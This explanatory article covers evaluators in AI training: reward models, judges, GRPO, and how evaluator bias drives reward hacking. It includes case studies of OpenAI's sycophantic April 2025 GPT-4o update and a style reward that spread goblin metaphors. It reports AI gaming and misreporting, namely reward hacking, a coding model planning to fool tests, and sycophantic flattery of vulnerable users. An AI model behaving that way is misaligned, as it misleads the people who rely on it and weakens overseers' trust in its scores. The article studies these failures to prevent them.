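# Designing and specifying the evaluator in generator-evaluator AI systems

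## What an evaluator is and how its judgements change a generator

In a generator-evaluator AI system, one component (the generator) produces outputs and another (the evaluator) judges them. The generator is usually a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, and its outputs may be answers to questions, essays, proofs or computer code. The evaluator's judgement can be used to change the generator's parameters through training, to pick one output from several, or to give the generator feedback for a second draft. Companies that build chat assistants and coding models use such pairings at several stages of training, because training requires far more outputs than people can read and mark.

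*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compares the generator and evaluator to a student and the teaching assistant who grades the homework. Each week's answers reflect the previous week's marks. If the professor wants clear reasoning but the assistant is in a hurry and tends to give longer answers more marks, the answers will get longer. Neither student nor assistant has to intend this, and the professor may not notice for months because the marks are going up.

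### Kinds of evaluator

For chat assistants the classic evaluator is the reward model, a language model with an added output layer that turns a prompt (the user's request) and an answer into a single number. Developers build it from human comparisons. They show people a prompt with two answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model until its scores predict the choices. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

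$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the answer the person chose. The loss is 0.13 if that answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

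The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The formula also has no term for truth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that human comparisons are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A reward model that fits such data well will also give higher scores for confidence.

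A judge is a language model that developers use as an evaluator, often just by giving it written instructions. Many developers also supply a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria it meets, some of which may be negative. Anyone can read and edit a rubric, which is an advantage over a reward model, whose criteria are encoded in its parameters. Judges and reward models can overlap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer and then derive a score from it. A critic is an evaluator that returns written criticism, with or without a score.

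Mathematics and logic need an evaluator that checks whether reasoning is correct, regardless of what readers think of it. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models, which predict whether a solution ends in the correct answer, from process reward models, which score each step. The choice between them depends on the developer's goal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, notes that accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is an evaluator error only if the designer cares about the steps. Papers use "verifier" loosely. Plesner and colleagues apply it to judges with rubrics, and Gupta and Joshi apply it even to simple scripts.

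Those scripts are automatic tests, the last main kind of evaluator. A program compares a final number with an answer key, runs the generator's code against a set of test inputs, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. These tests don't depend on a model's judgement, and researchers have widely assumed that they are hard to game. They do make mistakes. For example, a checker that compares characters may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of popular mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

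The kind of mistake an evaluator makes matters as much as how many it makes. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (right answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A language model doing the same job produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Code tests are also automatic, but they tend to err towards acceptance, because a wrong program can pass every test someone thought to write.

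### Two similar components

The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the generator, and the critic is a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. In language-model training, this network (the value function) takes a half-written answer and predicts the score the finished answer will get. The algorithm subtracts the prediction from the actual score to determine whether the answer did better or worse than expected. This critic predicts the evaluator's score rather than applying a separate standard, so if the evaluator scores flattery too highly, the critic learns to predict high scores for flattery.

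A generative adversarial network, a design once popular for making images, also pairs two models. Its discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones while its generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. The two networks normally train together, and the only standard is resemblance to the real data. Training rewards the generator for fooling the discriminator, whereas a generator that fools the evaluators described above is a failure of the system.

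### From judgement to changed behaviour

The simplest use of a judgement is selection. In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the generator, but developers can also train it to imitate the selected outputs, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

Written feedback doesn't change the generator's parameters either. The critic's text goes into the generator's next prompt, and the generator writes a new version. This repeats until the work passes or the rounds run out. A written objection includes information that a score lacks, such as what to fix. But if the objection is mistaken, a generator that follows it will spoil something that was fine.

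Training has the most lasting effect. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the generator under training, $x$ a prompt, $y$ the generator's output and $r$ the reward, the number that training pushes the generator to increase. The second term is a penalty for drift. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over outputs of the new generator, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become than it was under the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It grows large when the generator often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. The constant $\beta$ sets how much that costs.

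Developers use the penalty because the starting model is already good at many things, and because an evaluator's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data. The penalty is less common than textbooks suggest. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set $\beta$ to zero after finding that the penalty did not improve results, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in their setting the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

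The objective leaves open how a reward becomes a change in the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the generator write a group of outputs to the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. For example, a generator might write eight answers to a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the generator learns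 nothing from that prompt.

The generator learns only from score differences within a group. If a judge gives every answer to a prompt ten points too many, this does no harm, because subtracting the group's mean removes the excess. But even a tiny preference can have a large effect, because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify it. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives seven of them 0.70 and the eighth 0.71 because it opens with a compliment. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer among the eight. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which barely changes this.) Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation, partly for this reason.

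An evaluator's accuracy on separate verdicts is an incomplete guide to its value in training. Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on medical questions with different judges. GPT OSS 20B agreed better than Grok 4.20 with their reference judges, which were stronger models used to check results. The model trained with GPT OSS 20B nevertheless scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46. The comparison does not isolate a cause, but Plesner and colleagues point out that their agreement measure ignores the weights of the criteria and the ranking of competing answers to the same prompt, and that the advantage used in training depends on both.

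### What a score contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{systematic bias} + \text{noise}$$

Bias depends on some feature of the output, such as its length or a flattering tone, and recurs whenever that feature is present, while noise doesn't depend on any such feature. In practice nobody can observe true quality directly, so treating a score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise helps us think about the score but doesn't tell us how to correct it.

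Even purely random errors in an evaluator reduce the benefit of selecting by its scores. Suppose that quality and the evaluator's error are independent, that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the system keeps the best-scoring of 16 outputs. The variances add, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.77 above the mean, so the winning score averages about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Gao and colleagues show that under these assumptions the gain divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances, which are equal here. The chosen output is therefore about 1.25 better than average, and the other 1.25 of its score comes from the evaluator's error. A perfect evaluator would have chosen an output 1.77 better than average.

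Halving the standard deviation of the error to 0.5 reduces the total variance to 1.25, of which quality makes up four fifths. The winning score is about 1.97, with about 1.58 from quality and 0.39 from error. The better evaluator selects a better output with a lower score, so choosing between the two evaluators by their winning scores would lead to the wrong choice.

In this model, more selection keeps improving the output, even as the score becomes more misleading in absolute terms. With 1,000 outputs and the noisier evaluator, the winner's quality rises to about 2.3, and the error rises by just as much. True reward did eventually fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they concluded that something other than this simple kind of noise had to be involved.

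Training also tolerates random mistakes fairly well. If a checker randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the expected reward is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so learning is slower but still favours right answers. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and a model's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, against 75.85% with clean rewards. But tolerance varies, and another model in the same study collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

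Bias is more dangerous than random noise, because a generator can learn to produce the feature that triggers it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) gave models arithmetic tasks and built consistent mistakes into the checker. Systematically rejecting some right answers had effects similar to random noise, but systematically accepting some wrong ones could stall progress or ruin the model. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The settings are artificial, but the mechanism follows from comparing answers within a group. An answer with a reliable trigger beats the others in its group every time it appears, so the generator produces it more often in the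 next round.

### Specification gaming, reward hacking and over-optimisation

Specification gaming means meeting the stated criteria without achieving their purpose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells a well-known early case from a collection that DeepMind researchers published in 2020. In a boat-racing game, the designers wanted the system to finish the race, but it drove the boat in fast circles to collect power-ups because that scored better.

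Reward hacking is specification gaming in which a model raises its reward or score without doing the task as intended. The boat is one example. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of their sum, saying it occurs when the average bias in the scores rises during training but average true quality does not. This definition does not require the model to intend to cheat, so it covers both a coding model that writes out a plan to fool the tests and a chat model that has drifted into longer and longer answers.

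Most of these rewards are proxy rewards, numbers that stand in for the quality the designers want. Over-optimisation is training or selecting so hard on a proxy that its score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised generator may score just as well on new prompts as on old ones, so testing it on held-out prompts will not expose the problem if the same evaluator scores the outputs.

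### Wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

The racing game counted its points correctly, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. Rogero's paper mentions another early case, in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball and a human observer judged whether it had. The claw learned to fool the observer by hovering in front of the ball. Here the criterion was right, but the observer applied it wrongly.

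Criteria themselves can be wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a classification of these errors into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In the homework example, a marking scheme might give neatness more weight than correctness (misweighting), treat the number of references as a measure of research (ontological), or cover only the first page (scope).

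Both faults end up in the bias term of the score, and they look alike on the training curve, because in both cases the reward rises without the work improving. They need very different remedies, though. Gupta and Joshi stress that a better judge corrects only wrong verdicts. If the rubric is at fault, a more accurate judge will reward the wrong thing more consistently, and somebody has to rewrite the criteria.

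Distinguishing a judge that misapplies its rubric from a rubric that is incomplete requires a separate evaluation from outside the training loop. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of stronger judges, who apply the same rubric to the same outputs, and a separate overall comparison without a rubric. If the panel does not confirm the gains seen in training, the training judge was applying the rubric badly. If it does, but the comparison without a rubric still favours the model from before training, the rubric omits something that matters.

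## User ratings as a reward: the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a more serious case cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking "so clearly and powerfully".

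Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

### What a third signal can do

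By that account, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers and then applies reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. When choosing these signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not publish the weights or explain what the primary signal measured.

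A signal can lose influence without anyone lowering its weight. In the following invented example, a user asks about a plan to put all their savings into a cafe, and the generator writes a candid answer and a flattering one.

| | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Total of two signals** | | **0.83** | **0.69** |
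| User approval | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Total of three signals** | | **0.92** | **0.96** |

With two signals, the candid answer scores 0.14 higher than the flattering one. Adding approval puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, although the quality and safety scores and their weights don't change. Quality's share of the total weight falls from 70% to 54%. Any approval weight above about 0.23 reverses the order. At 0.1, the candid answer would still score higher, by 0.86 to 0.78.

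The new margin is narrow, but that may not matter much, because an algorithm such as GRPO magnifies small differences. With only these two answers, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether the margin is 0.14 or 0.04. (OpenAI has not disclosed which algorithm it used.) The safety signal has no influence here despite its weight, because it gives both answers the same score.

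The scores are invented, but the weights come from an experiment at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's message would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users give to about 0.1% of messages. They trained three versions of a Llama model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and Love at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so the trade-off between the signals occurred across the training run rather than within a single answer.

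In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the lighter Love weight produced 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the heavier one 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The tone became more cheerful, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lighter weight and 2.8% with the heavier one. In the heavier version, the model sometimes repeated "bye" turn after turn. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one.

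Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the heavier weight on approval. That seems to understate the effect of the lighter weight, which limited the distortion but still produced a model that said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

### How the update passed review

Offline evaluations, one of OpenAI's four main kinds of pre-release check, run the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. In the passage that Georgetown Law reproduces, OpenAI asks for an assistant that is useful to people without flattering them or always taking their side. Sycophancy was not hard to test for either,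 since public test sets existed and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. These tests largely did not cover cases where the model tells a well-meaning user that a bad plan is brilliant. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

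Experienced staff came closest to catching the problem during what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which they talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how clearly they identified the reason. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

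OpenAI overruled these objections because of the A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users. These tests compare versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users preferred the new model, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This was much weaker evidence than it looked. If people click thumbs-up too readily for flattery, training on those clicks will produce more flattery, which will raise the number of clicks in a test. A real improvement would also raise it, so the result could not show which had happened. Side-by-side preferences have much the same weakness, and even the return rate, which is less directly tied to the reward, favoured HH. The testers' complaint was the only evidence that did not depend on what users enjoyed.

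The Meta experiment also used one signal as both the reward and the main result. The 28% rise in hearts shows that the training achieved its stated objective. A separate reward model, trained on the preferences of expert annotators, detected the drop in helpfulness.

### Do people prefer agreement?

A 2023 study at Anthropic had already found that preference models, the reward models built from human comparisons, often favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers over accurate ones when users held common misconceptions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites the study's further finding that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs when truthfulness and other qualities were held constant.

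More recent measurements suggest that people's preference for agreeable answers is modest on average but strong in some cases. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three sets of human comparisons by how much they agreed with the user. They took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the user, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators in five countries. Much of this was harmless, because users are often right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

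Reward models trained on human comparisons can favor a wrong answer because the user suggested it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) retested five of these models on questions they had judged correctly, this time with the user suggesting a wrong answer. They switched to the user's answer in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Suppressing an internal direction associated with agreement often lowered this rate, but on one set of mathematics questions it raised one model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7%.

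Shapira and colleagues work out how such a bias changes the generator. On a prompt containing a false belief, suppose that every answer agreeing with the user scores $d$ more than every correction, and that all answers of each kind score the same. Under the objective with a drift penalty $\beta$ given earlier, the best possible generator has

$$\text{new odds of agreement} = e^{d/\beta} \times \text{old odds of agreement}$$

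If $d$ equals $\beta$, a model that agreed half the time will now agree 73% of the time, and one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time. The same bias in the reward therefore raises agreement by far more percentage points where the model already agreed about half the time.

To measure how common the bias is, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. As the theory predicts, sycophancy under best-of-N selection rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others.

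They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since someone who holds a misconception is likely to rate a correction poorly. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. The gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits this conjecture but does not establish it, because the two datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions.

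### How much the thumbs explain

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and there are good reasons to still treat it as one. The company changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison of the model trained with and without the thumbs signal. Nor did it trace the sycophancy to one reward, as it later did in another case with a style reward that favoured goblins. Its statements are also hard to reconcile. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, issued earlier the same week, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, but the later account presents it as an additional signal in this update.

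Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a late-March release known as GG, was also among those that chief executive Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. If the thumbs signal was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources still blame that signal for the sycophancy of HH, the April update, saying that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

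ChatGPT's memory feature may have contributed to the sycophancy independently of any change to the rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

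*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general challenge, based on tests of three open models at successive stages of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The tested models are small and learned from prepared datasets, not from the clicks of live users, and much of the text they imitated came from larger models that had been through preference training. Still, the result fits OpenAI's wording, which described the primary signal as having restrained an existing tendency.

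### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give spot checks more weight and offer some users an opt-in trial phase. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. This last promise addresses the failure in April, when OpenAI let user data outweigh its testers' doubts. In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) added that the company had changed how it used feedback, but did not describe the change.

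OpenAI's most concrete remedy was to add another reward signal. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real traffic and used the score in training. On an offline evaluation, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. OpenAI did not say whether the same scorer supplied both the training reward and these results. If it did, any flattery the scorer misses would be neither penalized in training nor counted in the results.

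Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that nobody outside OpenAI could verify its fixes. Outside researchers have since tested newer models. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, cites researchers who found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and others who found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs. These findings support the claim that the behaviour improved, but they don't show which change was responsible. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

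### Whether approval can be a safe reward

Han and colleagues argue for learning from users because expert annotators working from guidelines, the usual alternative, may not share users' priorities. OpenAI also considers user feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both treat the problem as one of balance.

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy reflects what raters prefer, so a more accurate model of those preferences will reproduce it more faithfully. They see this as a reason to take supervision from explicit rules or from other models, but these can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and one rubric rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rubrics that emphasised 20 such values agreed inappropriately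 in 39.9% of answers, against 36.9% with rubrics that favoured their opposites. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to cause problems, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

OpenAI's first proposal was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret flattery they enjoyed at the time, but HH had also done better on the obvious measure of long-term satisfaction, which is whether users return. Similarly, Meta users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Return rates may take longer than thumbs ratings to become misleading, but using them as a reward can still encourage flattery.

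Two proposals keep the approval signal but limit its influence. Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires a detector of agreement that the generator cannot learn to evade, and they have not tested the full method. Han and colleagues suggest counting approval only when the helpfulness score is already high. In the cafe example, a minimum quality score of 0.7 would exclude the flattering answer no matter how much weight approval had. They left that experiment for later, and the approach would depend on a quality score that does not itself reward flattery.

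## A style reward that favoured goblins: auditing a reward signal at OpenAI

Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. A year after the sycophantic update, OpenAI traced this habit to a single reward signal, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search.

No evaluation or training metric flagged the habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed, which is understandable because a single mention of a goblin does no harm, and a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be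 rare.

With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more noticeable, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the goblins appeared mostly in one called Nerdy, whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

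The prompt partly explains this, because a request for playful language invites odd metaphors. It doesn't easily explain why mentions kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that the training for the personality was also a cause.

### Comparing outputs with and without the word

Reinforcement learning produces many scored outputs for the same task. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

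This test needs no new training run. Because it compares outputs for the same task, differences in task difficulty can't be mistaken for differences in output quality. GRPO also compares outputs for the same task, so if those with goblins consistently scored higher, training would make goblins more common, whatever the reason for the higher scores.

OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage, the number of datasets or the figures for its other rewards. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If positive and negative results were equally likely and the datasets independent, 16 or more positives would occur about once in 75 tries. That is decent but not overwhelming evidence, and it is weaker if OpenAI checked many rewards. If there were hundreds of datasets, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

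A bigger gap is that the paired outputs differ in more than one word. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. In a direct test, four reward models tended to give higher scores to answers without a particular keyword. Yet all four gave higher average scores to answers with the keyword when the generator's keyword answers were also better in quality. A comparison like OpenAI's would have made the reward models appear to favour the keyword.

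The distinction matters little for predicting what training will do, but a lot for choosing a remedy. If the evaluator rewards the word itself, developers can correct the evaluator. If it rewards playfulness, and the generator's playful answers happen to contain goblins, another verbal tic could replace them once they are removed. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors, a claim that goes somewhat further than the comparison supports. Replacing the goblins with equally playful alternatives and scoring the answers again would have been a better test, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

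An auditor also cannot dismiss a preference because it is small. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored every output with two judges that differed in a trait, then split the reward into the average of the two scores and half their difference. The difference made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but removing it stopped the trained model from acquiring the trait.

### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

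OpenAI applied the reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared in other outputs. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Similar proportional increases can differ greatly in absolute terms. For example, mentions could triple from 40 to 120 per thousand Nerdy answers and from 0.5 to 1.5 per thousand others. Still, the reward was changing answers it had never scored, because the model uses the same parameters under every prompt and nothing in the objective confined the change to Nerdy answers.

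OpenAI describes a feedback loop that made this worse:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the word.

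The fourth step spreads the word beyond the Nerdy condition, because a model can learn the habit from example answers without any Nerdy reward. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were used as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the reused data from direct transfer during reinforcement learning.

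Reused data would explain why the habit persisted without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was too far along in training to benefit fully, so after employees noticed goblins in Codex, OpenAI told the model to stop mentioning them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans references to goblins, pigeons and all other animals or creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared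 twice in a prompt that OpenAI posted on GitHub earlier the same week.

The evidence that these fixes work is weak. The drop in GPT-5.4 followed the removal of a prompt, so it is not evidence about the effect of removing the reward. The Codex instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's parameters. A word filter works only for verbal tics that someone has identified, and a careless one would also delete legitimate mentions of frogs.

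### When a habit stays put

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why some habits spread. They trained two small open models to include "Goblin" in their answers, varying the system prompt between training runs, and then counted how often the word appeared under other prompts. With 15 training prompts and three more behaviours, this produced 120 trained models. They measured narrowness as a behaviour's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts.

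Habits spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its state with no system prompt. When the prompt moved the model further from this default, the habit tended to stay more confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" spread the goblin habit almost everywhere. Training under a prompt for a playful mentor mostly confined the habit to that prompt, where goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common than elsewhere.

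That result casts some doubt on the idea that the Nerdy reward spread goblins directly, since Nerdy was also a playful mentor. The experiment used imitation on small models rather than reinforcement learning on a very large one, which may explain the difference. Earlier training also mattered. When a model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, later goblin training under a persona spread widely, and the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Even sycophancy training spread more after goblin training, with the gap falling from 20.7 points to 7.4. A model whose general training data already contain goblins is in a similar position, so OpenAI's reuse of model outputs in training seems important.

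Zhao and colleagues also tried to confine the habit. They either added a drift penalty that applied only when the model had no system prompt, or mixed in the original model's answers to prompts given without a system prompt (replay). The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins after training under the "helpful assistant" prompt.

| | No safeguard | Drift penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
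| Qwen3-4B, training prompt | 56.0% | 61.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, other prompts | 39.4% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training prompt | 60.1% | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other prompts | 50.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |

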